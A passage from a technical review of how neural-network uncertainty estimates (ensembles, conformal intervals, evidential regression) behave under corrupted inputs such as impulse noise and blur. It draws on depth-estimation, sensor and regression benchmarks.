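In their tests on small greyscale pictures of clothing, low frequencies dominated in 86% of the inputs but in only about 18% to 51% of the intermediate feature maps when $L < 1$. The low-frequency contraction their proof relies on still held in every case they checked with $L < 1$, and in at least 85% of cases on average under a looser limit or none. They could also construct counterexamples by changing an image step by step while keeping its features almost constant. Low-pass filters between the blocks prevented the low-frequency counterexamples but greatly reduced accuracy.

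These results offer little protection against impulse noise, which corrupts pixels independently and so adds power at all frequencies. If that power is spread evenly and the network reduces the image fourfold in each direction, only about a sixteenth of it lies in the preserved band. However, blur also alters mainly the high frequencies, by removing fine detail, and the manuscript model's uncertainty did rise under blur. Lost frequencies alone therefore can't explain why the model responded differently to noise and blur.

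Later work controls distances more tightly but has not removed the obstacle. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks*, use two parameters to set the upper and lower bounds for a whole network, and argue that capping each layer separately controls the network only loosely. When they fitted the line $y = 50x$, a network with spectral normalisation needed a cap of about 100, while theirs needed 50. However, their basic design has as many outputs as inputs, and adding a layer that reduces the dimension would break the lower bound. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) still treats feature collapse as a problem and uses residual networks with capped layers to counter it.

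### Networks that make the same mistake

An ensemble's spread measures disagreement between its members, and they can agree on a wrong answer. Let $f(x)$ be the true value and let network $i$ predict

$$\mu_i(x) = f(x) + b(x) + e_i(x),$$

where $b$ is an error that all the networks share and $e_i$ is the individual deviation of network $i$, with mean zero and variance $v$. The expected squared error of one network is $b^2 + v$. The spread around the ensemble mean estimates only $v$, because $b$ cancels in the subtraction. More networks improve the estimate of $v$ and leave $b$ as invisible as before.

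Suppose five networks are given a noisy photograph of a forty-year-old and estimate ages of 73, 74, 75, 76 and 77. The ensemble's mean estimate is wrong by 35 years, but the standard deviation of the five estimates is only 1.4 years. The reported uncertainty stays small unless the networks' variance heads predict a higher variance for the noisy image.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* that methods of this kind leave out bias. They trained a deep ensemble on artificial data in which the target oscillates rapidly on the left of the input range, with almost no noise. The networks had not yet learned the oscillation and all missed it in the same way, so the epistemic estimate stayed low there, even though this was where the model had learned least. The aleatoric estimate was too high because the variance heads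 had fitted the shared error as noise.

On training data, the total uncertainty can be about right even when its division into parts is wrong, because the variance heads can learn the size of the shared error from the targets. They have no targets for corrupted inputs, so the shared error can be absent from both parts.

The networks in an ensemble are likely to share errors because they usually share a design and a training set. Jiménez and colleagues point out that such an ensemble measures the variation due to the training procedure, but not the variation that would come from collecting a different dataset. Detlefsen and colleagues add that both deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout produce correlated networks. Dropout's passes use subsets of one set of weights. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) warns that epistemic estimates are generally unreliable when a model underfits, and that even the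 largest models probably underfit somewhere.

The cancellation of $b$ follows from algebra, and the experiment shows that a large shared error can occur on clean data. How large the shared error becomes under noise or blur depends on the networks and the corruption, and can only be found by testing.

### Conformal intervals that cannot widen

Because the half-width $Q$ of a basic split conformal interval comes from the calibration set, no corruption of a new input can change it.

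A corruption can reduce coverage from about 90% to at most about 10% without changing the interval width. Suppose it shifts every prediction by the same amount $b$, with $|b| > 2Q$. If an interval covered the truth before the shift, the clean error was at most $Q$. The new error is then at least $|b| - Q > Q$, so the interval now misses. Only the roughly 10% of intervals that missed before can cover the truth afterwards. With $Q = 7$ years, a shift of 15 years is enough.

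Intervals of the form $\hat{y}(x) \pm Q\,\sigma(x)$, where a variance head outputs $\sigma(x)$, widen under corruption only if $\sigma(x)$ grows. Calibration on clean data sets $Q$ but gives no information about how $\sigma(x)$ behaves on noisy inputs.

### What evidential regression leaves undetermined

Evidential regression is meant to avoid these limits with a single network, because its output $\nu$, the count of imaginary observations, should fall on unfamiliar inputs. But *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) shows that the training data can't determine $\nu$.

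The network fits a Student-t distribution with centre $\gamma$, $2\alpha$ degrees of freedom and squared width $\beta(1+\nu)/(\nu\alpha)$. The outputs $\beta$ and $\nu$ thus affect the fit only through the combination $c = \beta(1+\nu)/\nu$. In terms of $c$, the two variances are

$$\text{aleatoric} = \frac{c}{\alpha-1}\cdot\frac{\nu}{1+\nu}, \qquad \text{epistemic} = \frac{c}{\alpha-1}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\nu}.$$

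The aleatoric and epistemic variances sum to $c/(\alpha-1)$ for every $\nu$. The training data can determine this sum, but not how it splits between the two. If the sum is 500, then $\nu = 4$ gives an aleatoric variance of 400 and an epistemic variance of 100, while $\nu = 1/4$ gives 100 and 400. Both fit the training data equally well. Chodavarapu's printed formula for total uncertainty is the epistemic term alone, so it depends directly on the undetermined split.

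Whenever there is any error, the extra penalty, $\lambda|y-\gamma|(2\nu+\alpha)$, is smaller at a smaller $\nu$, so the ideal solution sends $\nu$ to zero whatever the data look like. In practice, training ends long before that. Meinert and colleagues trained 50 networks on 1,000 points from a noisy cubic curve and found that the final $\nu$ depended mainly on the errors in the first few passes through the data. Where the early errors were large, $\nu$ fell quickly and stayed low. The epistemic output therefore largely reflects how fast the network learned each region. The aleatoric output was also wrong, peaking at about 0.7 although the noise had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere.

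Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, prove the same ambiguity in a more general setting. For a common class of penalties, though not the one above, they also show that the penalty's strength sets a budget of epistemic uncertainty for the whole training set. They compared the evidential estimates with the spread of predictions from ordinary networks retrained on many fresh samples. The two differed substantially, and changing the penalty's strength did not bring them much closer.

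Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, tested whether epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the training data grow, as it should. In evidential classifiers, it stayed almost constant while accuracy improved. They attribute this to the loss, which fits the output to a fixed target that does not depend on the number of examples. Their main proof covers classification and extends to only some of the regression methods.

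Even critics of the method see value in it. Meinert and colleagues write that if high uncertainty only sends a case to a human, its exact value matters less, and a heuristic that needs no unfamiliar data for training is still highly valuable. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that evidential methods probably do well at detecting unfamiliar inputs because the task only requires ranking inputs by uncertainty. In the cubic experiment, the epistemic output rose outside the training range.

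Meinert and colleagues found that, on photographs with depth labels, the epistemic output was nearly the same as the width of the fitted Student-t distribution. An ordinary Gaussian variance head also separated familiar from unfamiliar scenes. Longer training improved this separation but worsened the head's calibration. The evidential mathematics may therefore contribute little to the useful signal.

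The strength of this defence depends on how people use the uncertainty. An alarm threshold works if the uncertainty ranks inputs correctly, but a 90% interval also requires the uncertainty to have the right scale. Even the correct ranking is not guaranteed, since the manuscript model's epistemic uncertainty did not rise sharply on scripts absent from its training data.

### Networks that fall back on a cautious guess

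None of this proves that the uncertainty must stay flat, and there is evidence that it often rises without any special design. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets with inputs increasingly unlike their training data. The outputs tended to move towards one constant, close to the best prediction possible without using the input.

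If a Gaussian variance head must give the same output for every input, it minimises its average loss by predicting the mean of the training labels and reporting their variance. With equal numbers of patches labelled 900, 990 and 1300, it would predict the year 1063 with a standard deviation of 171 years. A model that gave this answer for every noisy page would have a mean error of 158 years, but its 90% intervals would extend 281 years either side, wide enough for anyone to notice the failure. The manuscript model's error of over 200 years suggests that its predictions did not settle at this constant, although the best constant for its evidential loss may not be exactly the same.

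Kang and colleagues trace the behaviour to the size of the internal signals. A trained layer responds strongly to a limited set of directions, and the features of familiar inputs lie mostly along them. Features of unfamiliar inputs fit these directions less well, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then comes mainly from the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. In the networks they examined, the biases alone produced roughly the best constant answer, meaning the one that minimises average training loss when the input is ignored. This is also a kind of feature collapse, but the features collapse to a point where the network's output is cautious.

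The shrinking signals were measured in image classifiers. The proof covers a simplified case, deep networks with two classes and a particular loss, so the evidence for regression is experimental. It comes mainly from two datasets, one of skin-lesion images from different countries and the other UTKFace, a set of face images with ages as the targets. In both, the predicted distribution moved towards the constant as the inputs differed more from the training data. The face images were altered with increasing Gaussian blur.

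Impulse noise on the same faces had the opposite effect. As the noise increased, the internal signals grew and the predicted ages rose, moving further from the constant. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, but they say they are not sure.

This comes close to the manuscript failure, but it doesn't establish that the uncertainty stayed flat. The measure of distance was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a prediction with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a constant with $\mu_*$ and $\sigma_*$, is

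$$\ln\frac{\sigma_*}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu-\mu_*)^2}{2\sigma_*^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

The distance can be near zero only if the predicted mean and standard deviation are both close to those of the constant, so a small distance implies a wide interval. A large distance could come from a narrow interval or from a mean far from the constant's. The rising ages show that the mean moved, but Kang and colleagues do not report the standard deviations under impulse noise separately.

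A regressor seems less likely to fall back to the constant when its signals stay large. Blur removes edges and texture, which leaves the network less to respond to. Impulse noise adds sharp contrasts, and if these resemble something the network uses, such as wrinkles or pen strokes, they can produce a strong signal for a wrong answer. In a digit classifier, adversarial changes also made the signals grow and moved the outputs away from the constant. But in Kang and colleagues' tests on small photographs of objects, increasing noise moved the outputs towards the constant. The effect seems to depend on both the corruption and what the network has learned to detect.

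Falling back to the average label also helps only if the reported uncertainty can change. A network trained on squared error alone has no variance output, so it may drift towards that average on unfamiliar inputs without any warning.

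## Is impulse noise more harmful than other corruptions?

Impulse noise often raises a regressor's error more than other corruptions do, but there are many exceptions. In a 2023 benchmark of depth estimation, it was the worst corruption for 6 of 10 indoor models but only 2 of 32 outdoor ones. Results on sensor signals are also mixed. None of these studies measured reported uncertainty, so they show only where silent failure could arise.

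### How impulse noise changes an input

Let $x_i$ be the brightness of pixel $i$, or the value of sample $i$ in a recording, on a scale from 0 to 1. Impulse noise with replacement probability $p$ gives

$$x'_i = \begin{cases} x_i & \text{with probability } 1-p, \\ r_i & \text{with probability } p, \end{cases}$$

independently for each pixel. In salt-and-pepper noise, the replacement value $r_i$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In random-valued impulse noise, it can be anything from 0 to 1. Either way, a replaced pixel keeps no trace of its original value. Gaussian noise instead adds $\sigma\epsilon_i$ to every pixel, where $\epsilon_i$ is standard Gaussian noise, so some of the original value survives everywhere.

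The mean squared change, or power, of salt-and-pepper noise at a pixel of brightness $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x'-x)^2\big] = p\,\frac{x^2+(1-x)^2}{2},$$

which is $p/4$ for a mid-grey pixel. With a tenth of the pixels replaced, this equals 0.025, the same as for Gaussian noise with $\sigma \approx 0.16$. But the salt-and-pepper noise changes one grey pixel in ten by 0.5 and leaves the other nine intact, while the Gaussian noise changes nearly all of them slightly and only about one in 640 by 0.5 or more. Blur is milder in this respect. A blurred pixel is an average of its neighbours, so it can't be brighter or darker than all of them, and flat areas stay as they were.

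Salt-and-pepper noise and Gaussian noise of equal power have almost the same spatial frequency spectrum, because independent errors at each pixel have equal average power at every frequency, whatever their distribution. Salt-and-pepper noise differs only in also reducing the average contrast by the fraction $p$. If one does more harm than the other at equal power, the likely reason is the size of the changes to individual pixels.

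Blur has a different spectrum because it only removes detail. A Gaussian blur with a width of $s$ pixels multiplies the contrast of a pattern with $f$ cycles per pixel by $e^{-2\pi^2 s^2 f^2}$. At $s = 1$, stripes that repeat every 20 pixels keep 95% of their contrast, but stripes that repeat every 4 pixels keep only 29%.

Impulse noise has several physical sources. A stuck pixel on a camera sensor records the same value whatever the light, but unlike the noise in the formula, it stays in the same place in every photograph. Transmission errors can also flip single bits. In an eight-bit image, flipping a pixel's highest bit changes its brightness by 128 out of 255, and flipping its lowest bit changes it by 1, so only some bit errors produce impulses. In a compressed file, a flipped bit usually corrupts a larger area of the image.

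Other sensors produce spikes. *CARLE* (Razzaq and Zhao, 2025), a study of machine bearings, attributes them to electrical interference, hardware faults and communication errors. *Hybrid Physics-AI Framework of Body Center of Mass Dynamics from Wrist-Worn Sensors* (Que, Breschi and Wang, 2026) adds brief shifts of the sensor on the wrist and loss of skin contact.

### Depth estimation from photographs

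The most detailed comparison comes from Kong, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *RoboDepth*. They tested 42 networks that estimate the distance to each point in a scene from a photograph. For the indoor tests, they applied 15 corruptions at four severities to photographs from the NYU Depth V2 dataset and ran ten models on them. Their error score is

$$\text{DEE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{AbsRel} + (1-\delta_1)\big],$$

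where AbsRel is the average error as a fraction of the true depth, and $\delta_1$ is the share of pixels whose predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the truth. A perfect model scores 0.

The table compares two of the ten. BTS is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. DPT is a transformer, which divides the image into patches and combines information from all of them at every layer. Shot noise comes from the random arrival of light at the sensor, and ISO noise is the grain that appears at high camera sensitivity. The growth factors are calculated from the published scores.

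| Condition | BTS error (convolutional) | Growth | DPT error (transformer) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.122 | – | 0.136 | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.175 | 1.4× | 0.174 | 1.3× |
| Motion blur | 0.231 | 1.9× | 0.155 | 1.1× |
| Defocus blur | 0.337 | 2.8× | 0.154 | 1.1× |
| Zoom blur | 0.372 | 3.0× | 0.232 | 1.7× |
| Shot noise | 0.392 | 3.2× | 0.191 | 1.4× |
| Gaussian noise | 0.442 | 3.6× | 0.200 | 1.5× |
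| ISO noise | 0.474 | 3.9× | 0.199 | 1.5× |
| Impulse noise | 0.512 | 4.2× | 0.213 | 1.6× |

All four kinds of noise harmed BTS, a convolutional network, more than any blur did, and impulse noise harmed it most. Zoom blur did the most harm to DPT, a transformer, followed by impulse noise. DPT was slightly worse than BTS on clean photographs but had less than half its error under impulse noise.

The published table wrongly gives AdaBins, the baseline model, the same scores as BTS. Another table lists BTS's error under impulse noise as 136.9% of the baseline's, so AdaBins's error was about $0.512/1.369 \approx 0.37$. The same method gives 0.39 under Gaussian noise. With this correction, impulse noise was the worst corruption for six of the ten models.

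Kong and colleagues attribute the transformers' robustness to their ability to use information from distant parts of the image. Convolutional networks may also have a specific weakness. The ResNet-50 inside BTS begins with filters that cover 7 × 7 pixels, so if noise replaces a tenth of the pixels, each filter covers about five corrupted ones. The next step, max pooling, keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood, and an extreme pixel will often have produced it. This explanation is plausible, but the benchmark did not test it.

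Architecture can't be the whole explanation, because similar models also differ widely. Under impulse noise, a version of AdaBins built on ResNet-50 had an error of 0.519, against about 0.37 for the baseline version, which uses a different convolutional network. Two versions of a transformer called DepthFormer, pretrained on different image collections, had errors of 0.321 and 0.156. A small relative increase in error isn't always a sign of robustness. For one version of a model called SimIPU, the error grew only 1.3-fold under impulse noise, but it was already 0.372 on clean photographs.

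The ranking changed outdoors, where snow was the worst of 18 corruptions for most of the 32 models. The error of MonoDepth2, a widely used convolutional model, rose from 0.119 on clean images to 0.511 under snow and 0.389 under impulse noise. Kong and colleagues describe snow as randomly placed white pixels, which makes it similar to impulse noise, though it covers more of the image. DIFFNet's error was much higher under defocus blur (0.513) than under impulse noise (0.266). These rankings also depend on the severity settings, because level 3 of one corruption may not be as strong as level 3 of another.

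Noise and blur were both harmful in a medical benchmark. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Endoscopic Depth Estimation with Synthetically Corrupted Data*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested two depth models on surgical images altered by 16 types of corruption, each at five severities. JPEG compression, pixelation and a reduced number of colours did the least damage, and robustness to one corruption did not guarantee robustness to another. Slight brightening lowered one model's average relative error from 0.069 to 0.063.

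However, the combined score wrongly rewards instability. It multiplies the ratio of error to accuracy by $e^{-R}$, where $R$ increases as a model's results become less stable, and a lower score counts as better. The broad pattern may still hold, but small differences in the score, such as the one between the two models' averages of 5.55 and 5.66, mean little.

There is less evidence on newer depth models, because recent tests often omit impulse noise. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much nine kinds of corruption, not including impulse noise, changed the features of large pretrained networks. All nine changed the features of transformers less than those of convolutional networks of similar size. The corruption also worsened depth estimates computed from the features. *OpenDepth* (2026), a study of depth estimation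 in difficult conditions, also omits impulse noise, testing on darkness, snow, motion blur and Gaussian noise from the outdoor benchmark. It is therefore unclear whether the newest depth models are still particularly vulnerable to impulse noise.

### Bearings and wrist sensors

Razzaq and Zhao built CARLE to predict the remaining life of bearings from their vibration. They tested it with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 and with salt-and-pepper noise on 10% of the data points. On the XJTU-SY bearing dataset, the Gaussian noise had little effect and the salt-and-pepper noise did clearly more damage. On the PRONOSTIA dataset, both had moderate effects. They show these results in a graph without error figures, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

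The salt-and-pepper noise was probably stronger than the Gaussian noise. If the data ran from 0 to 1, the formula above gives it a power of at least 0.025, compared with 0.01 for the Gaussian noise. Part of the extra damage may come from this larger amplitude.

CARLE's inputs may also make it sensitive to spikes. Its first stage smooths the vibration signal, splits it into short windows and calculates seven features for each. One is kurtosis, which measures how much of a signal's variation comes from rare, extreme values:

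$$K = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the signal's mean and standard deviation. A Gaussian signal has a kurtosis of 3, and adding independent Gaussian noise leaves it unchanged. If spikes ten times the signal's standard deviation replace a tenth of its samples, the kurtosis rises to about 8.4 and the power increases elevenfold. Razzaq and Zhao note that high kurtosis usually indicates local damage such as a fatigue crack. A network trained on such features could therefore respond to a faulty sensor as if the bearing were failing. This could happen if the noise entered before the features were calculated, though smoothing would weaken the effect.

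In the wrist-sensor study, six of nine models lost less accuracy under salt-and-pepper noise, a type of impulse noise, than under Gaussian noise. Que and colleagues trained the models to estimate the acceleration of the body's centre of mass from a motion sensor on the wrist, using clean recordings of ten volunteers who walked, climbed stairs and stood up from a chair. They then added Gaussian or salt-and-pepper noise to the test recordings at the same five signal-to-noise ratios. The other three models were a fully connected network and two hybrids that trained such a network together with equations of body motion.

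Que and colleagues suggest that temporal context explains the difference. A fully connected network maps the current reading directly to an output, so a spike affects the prediction at full strength. Several of the more robust models used a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries information from one time step to the next. Gaussian noise corrupts every sample, but impulse noise of equal power corrupts only some, so an LSTM can draw on the clean samples around each spike.

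The LSTM's design also limits the damage from any one spike. Each of its memory cells is updated by

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t,$$

where $f_t$ and $i_t$ lie between 0 and 1, and $g_t$ lies between −1 and 1. However extreme the reading at time $t$, the new term $i_t g_t$ can't exceed 1 in size. A spike can still erase part of the memory by changing $f_t$, but its effect doesn't grow without limit. In a fully connected network with the common ReLU activation, which passes positive signals on unchanged, a spike twice as large can produce a response twice as large.

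Temporal context doesn't explain everything. One of the nine models was just equations of motion with 27 fitted parameters. It was the most sensitive to Gaussian noise but stayed fairly stable under salt-and-pepper noise. Que and colleagues reason that occasional bad samples leave the overall movement intact. But their accuracy measure is based on squared errors, and for a linear model, two noises with equal power and the same spectrum give about the same squared error. This model also squares the angular velocity, which should make large spikes more harmful. So the two noises may have differed in effective strength despite having the same nominal signal-to-noise ratio.

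CARLE also contains an LSTM, but spikes harmed it. The two results are compatible if CARLE's windows are long. At a replacement rate of 10%, the chance that a window of 100 samples contains no replaced samples is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. Nearly every time step that reaches the LSTM would then contain damaged features, and the LSTM would have almost no clean neighbouring steps to use in correcting them.

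### Why might blur raise reported uncertainty when impulse noise does not?

The manuscript-dating model's uncertainty tripled under strong blur but did not rise correspondingly under impulse noise. One possible explanation is that blurred pages resemble difficult examples in the training data. Even a clean collection of manuscript pages probably contains some faded ink and slightly soft scans. If the network makes larger errors on these, it learns to output higher uncertainty when strokes are faint or edges are soft. A blurred page has the same features, so the uncertainty rises even though the training data contained no artificial blur.

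Impulse noise has no such counterpart among the clean pages. It adds sharp contrasts, which on clean pages are more likely to appear with crisp, legible writing, so the noise could leave the reported uncertainty unchanged or even lower it.

The model's response to strong JPEG compression fits this idea. Compression softens fine detail but adds hard edges between blocks, and it raised the uncertainty less than strong blur did. Other evidence fits less well. Low contrast should resemble faded ink more closely than blur does, but it barely raised the uncertainty, though the error barely rose either. Chodavarapu also removed the blurriest patches before training, so the remaining soft examples must have been fairly mild.

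Blur could also raise uncertainty by weakening the network's internal signals, even if it doesn't resemble any training example. Kang and colleagues found that weakened signals tend to push a network towards a cautious average answer. Retraining the manuscript model without its faint and soft patches would help to separate the two explanations. If uncertainty still rose under blur, weakened signals would be the better explanation; otherwise, resemblance to difficult training examples would be.

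## Do some uncertainty methods respond to corruption better than others?

No uncertainty method has yet proved reliably better than the rest when inputs change. Methods differ, sometimes widely, but the best one on one dataset can be the worst on another. The two broadest comparisons cover shifts such as a new hospital or an unusually hot season, but not noise, blur or other damage to pixels. Tests with noise and blur are smaller, and most come from researchers evaluating their own methods.

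### Image regressors on unfamiliar data

In 2023, Gustafsson and colleagues tested ten methods on eight image-regression datasets and four variants of them. The tasks included counting cells under a microscope, measuring a heart chamber in an ultrasound scan and estimating a region's wealth from satellite pictures. Five methods always gave an interval: conformal prediction, an ensemble of ordinary regressors, a network with a variance head, an ensemble of such networks, and quantile regression. The other five added a rule for withholding uncertain predictions.

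All the regressors used the same type of network. Before testing, Gustafsson and colleagues adjusted the width of every method's intervals until they covered exactly 90% of a validation set that resembled the training data. Coverage far below 90% on the test set therefore comes from the change in the data. The table shows coverage for the five methods that always gave an interval.

| Dataset | Change in the test data | Conformal | Ensemble | Variance head | Ensemble with variance heads | Quantile regression |
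|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | none | 91% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Cells-Tails | cell counts outside the training range | 55% | 50% | 54% | 59% | 52% |
| Brain tumour size | scans of other patients | 89% | 88% | 87% | 87% | 88% |
| Regional wealth | other African countries | 87% | 87% | 84% | 87% | 82% |
| Skin lesion size | Australia instead of Austria | 71% | 74% | 80% | 82% | 72% |
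| Heart chamber volume | relaxed hearts instead of contracted ones | 60% | 71% | 73% | 80% | 71% |
| Building area | rural Austria instead of US cities | 64% | 77% | 70% | 81% | 76% |
| Area of cell nuclei | tissue prepared at other hospitals | 84% | 81% | 59% | 55% | 68% |

The overall Cells-Tails coverage figures understate the failure on unfamiliar counts because the test set also includes familiar ones. The training images contain 51 to 150 cells, and the test images contain 1 to 200. If the test counts are evenly spread and coverage stays at 90% within the training range, the intervals for counts outside it contain the true count only 10% to 27% of the time.

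Averaged over the six real datasets, the five methods have similar coverage, between 76% and 80%. On individual datasets, their coverage differs widely and their ranking changes. The ensemble with variance heads did best on skin lesions, heart chambers and buildings but worst on nuclei, where plain conformal prediction did best. On familiar images of nuclei, the ensemble's intervals were wider on average than the conformal ones, so narrower initial intervals do not explain its failure. Gustafsson and colleagues have no explanation for this result.

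The nuclei images also give a clear case of silent failure without damaged pixels. One rule for withholding predictions sets a limit on the variance head's output that rejects the most uncertain 5% of validation images. On the test images, the same limit rejected only 0.1%, even though the intervals covered just 59% of the true values. A similar limit on the disagreement within the ensemble rejected 5%, no more than on familiar images, with coverage at about 56%.

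On the heart chamber images, the variance limit did reject 31% of the test set. But coverage on the remaining images was 75%, barely above the 73% for the full set. The reported uncertainty had risen on many images, but not especially on those whose intervals missed the true value.

### Twelve methods at three degrees of shift

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* compares twelve methods on seven tabular datasets of engineering measurements, such as the ingredients and age of a concrete sample or the temperature and humidity at a power plant. Four of the methods are neural networks, six use decision trees and two use Gaussian processes. All give 95% intervals.

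Each method was tested under three conditions. In the first, the training and test sets were random splits of the same data. In the second, a soft shift, the test data were skewed towards one end of a variable such as temperature but still overlapped with the training data. In the third, a hard shift, the test data lay beyond the training range or came from a new regime. For instance, models trained on concrete up to 28 days old predicted the strength of older concrete, and models trained on jet engines with one type of fault predicted the remaining life of engines that could have another.

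The table shows ten of the twelve methods, with average widths given as a share of the target's full range. A Bayesian neural network learns a distribution for each weight instead of a single value, and its uncertainty comes partly from the spread of predictions across sampled weights. Conformalised quantile regression starts with the interval from quantile regression and moves both ends by an amount found on a calibration set.

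| Method | Type of model | Coverage, no shift | Coverage, soft shift | Coverage, hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression | neural network | 90% | 85% | 46% | 0.27 |
| Bayesian neural network | neural network | 96% | 90% | 54% | 0.29 |
| Deep ensemble | neural network | 96% | 91% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | neural network | 96% | 93% | 65% | 0.31 |
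| NGBoost (a variance model) | trees | 88% | 81% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Split conformal | trees | 96% | 89% | 48% | 0.22 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | trees | 96% | 91% | 56% | 0.31 |
| Gaussian process | Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Weighted conformal | trees | 96% | 95% | 88%, where it gave an interval | 0.36 |

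Among the eleven methods that always give an interval, coverage under hard shift ranged from 40% to 75%. The two Gaussian-process methods had the highest coverage, largely because their intervals were very wide. On a ship-engine dataset, one version covered every test point, but its intervals were useless because they were twice as wide as the target's whole range. Monte Carlo dropout had the highest coverage of the neural networks, and its intervals were narrower than the deep ensemble's.

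These averages don't show that any one method is best. A statistical test on a score that combines interval width and misses found no consistent difference between the eleven methods under hard shift (p = 0.63), though with only seven datasets it would probably have missed a moderate one. The kind of shift mattered more than the method. Average coverage was 46% on the five datasets whose test inputs lay outside the training range, and 81% on the two whose inputs resembled the training data but had a different relation to the target.

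Coverage also tended to fall more where error grew more, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across all pairs of method and dataset. This correlation would not have appeared if the intervals had widened in step with the errors. Gustafsson and colleagues saw the same general pattern in image data, with images of nuclei as the main exception.

A developer can't easily find the best method in advance. The researchers tuned each method on data like the training set, then compared the improvement in tuning with the improvement in testing. The correlation between the two was 0.33 without a shift, 0.40 under soft shift and 0.04 under hard shift. For one Gaussian-process method, the same kind of tuning choice cut coverage from 100% to 54% on the ship-engine data and raised it from 25% to 72% on the building-heating data.

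How far these results apply to corrupted inputs is uncertain. Old concrete may be stronger than any sample in the training set, whereas a noisy manuscript page still has a date within the training range. A method that predicts the average label with a very wide interval for unfamiliar inputs could therefore miss the concrete's strength but cover the page's date. In that respect, the hard shift may be a harsher test than pixel noise.

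The closest case to corruption is an aging air-quality sensor. The models were trained on its readings from March to November and tested on those from the following winter. In each month from December to March, the deep ensemble's 95% intervals covered only 77% to 84% of the true values. The Gaussian process covered even fewer, 69% to 74%, despite its high coverage elsewhere. It widens its intervals when inputs lie far from the training data, but the winter readings were probably too close for this to help much, since at most 1.6% of them fell outside the training range on any one input.

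### Weighted conformal prediction and the option to abstain

The weighted conformal method stayed closest to its stated coverage because it often gave no finite interval at all. Ordinary conformal prediction treats all calibration examples alike. The weighted version gives more influence to the ones that resemble the data in use. The weight of an input is

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)},$$

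the ratio of how common such an input is in use to how common it was in training. A classifier estimates this ratio by learning to tell training inputs from a batch of inputs collected during use, without needing their true values.

Each calibration example has a score that measures how far its true value lay outside the original interval. For a new input $x$, the true value is unknown, so the method counts its score as infinite. That infinite score has the share

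$$\frac{w(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)}$$

of the total weight, where the sum runs over the $n$ calibration examples. The method looks for an amount of widening that would be enough for 95% of the total weight. If the new input's own share exceeds 5%, no finite amount suffices and the interval becomes the whole number line, which counts as abstention. With 100 calibration examples of weight 1, this happens once $w(x)$ exceeds about 5.3. If every weight is equal, a finite interval needs at least 19 calibration examples.

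Under hard shift, the method abstained on 85% of the test points on average, and on every point in three of the seven datasets. This is hard to call a failure, since the calibration data contained nothing about that region. Without the weighting, the same intervals covered 56% of the true values and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

The intervals that the reweighting method did give were not always reliable. On concrete, it gave intervals for only about eight test points in each run, and 67% of them contained the true value. On the engines with the unfamiliar fault, it gave intervals for 63% of the points, and 97% of those contained the true value. That coverage isn't guaranteed, because reweighting can correct for a change in how common different inputs are but not for a change in what the same inputs imply about the target.

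A poor estimate of the weights might seem to be the cause of all this abstaining. The researchers checked this under soft shift, where they knew the exact ratio for six datasets. With exact weights, the method abstained on 28% of the points, compared with 26% with estimated ones. The real constraint was the number of relevant calibration examples, which they measured by the effective sample size:

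$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_j w(x_j)\big)^2}{\sum_j w(x_j)^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals $n$ when all weights are the same and shrinks as a few examples dominate. On a dataset of yacht designs it was about 7, and the method abstained on 76% of the points. On the four datasets where it was above 120, the method abstained on at most 1%.

The benchmark did not include photographs, but the formula suggests what would happen if a camera began to add impulse noise to every picture. A classifier could tell noisy pictures from clean ones almost perfectly, so the noisy ones would get very large weights and the method would abstain on nearly all of them, making the failure easy to notice. But a single noisy picture among thousands of clean ones would hardly affect the classifier, and the method could give it an ordinary interval.

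### Ranking errors and stating their size

An uncertainty estimate can be right in two separate ways. It can rank predictions correctly, with higher uncertainty for larger errors, and it can have the right scale, so that a 90% interval covers the truth 90% of the time. Researchers usually measure ranking with the Spearman correlation between uncertainty and error, and scale with coverage.

An uncertainty method can rank errors well without having the right scale, and vice versa. The Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the values, so dividing every reported standard deviation by ten leaves it unchanged but ruins the coverage. Basic split conformal intervals have the right scale on familiar data, but they are all the same width, so they can't rank predictions by uncertainty.

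This has a surprising consequence for corruption tests. Suppose that the errors on clean photographs are Gaussian and the 90% intervals cover exactly 90%. A corruption then makes every error ten times larger and leaves every reported standard deviation $\sigma_i$ as it was. The correlation within the corrupted set is exactly the same as before, because neither order has changed. But an interval now covers the truth only if

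$$10\,|e_i| \le 1.645\,\sigma_i,$$

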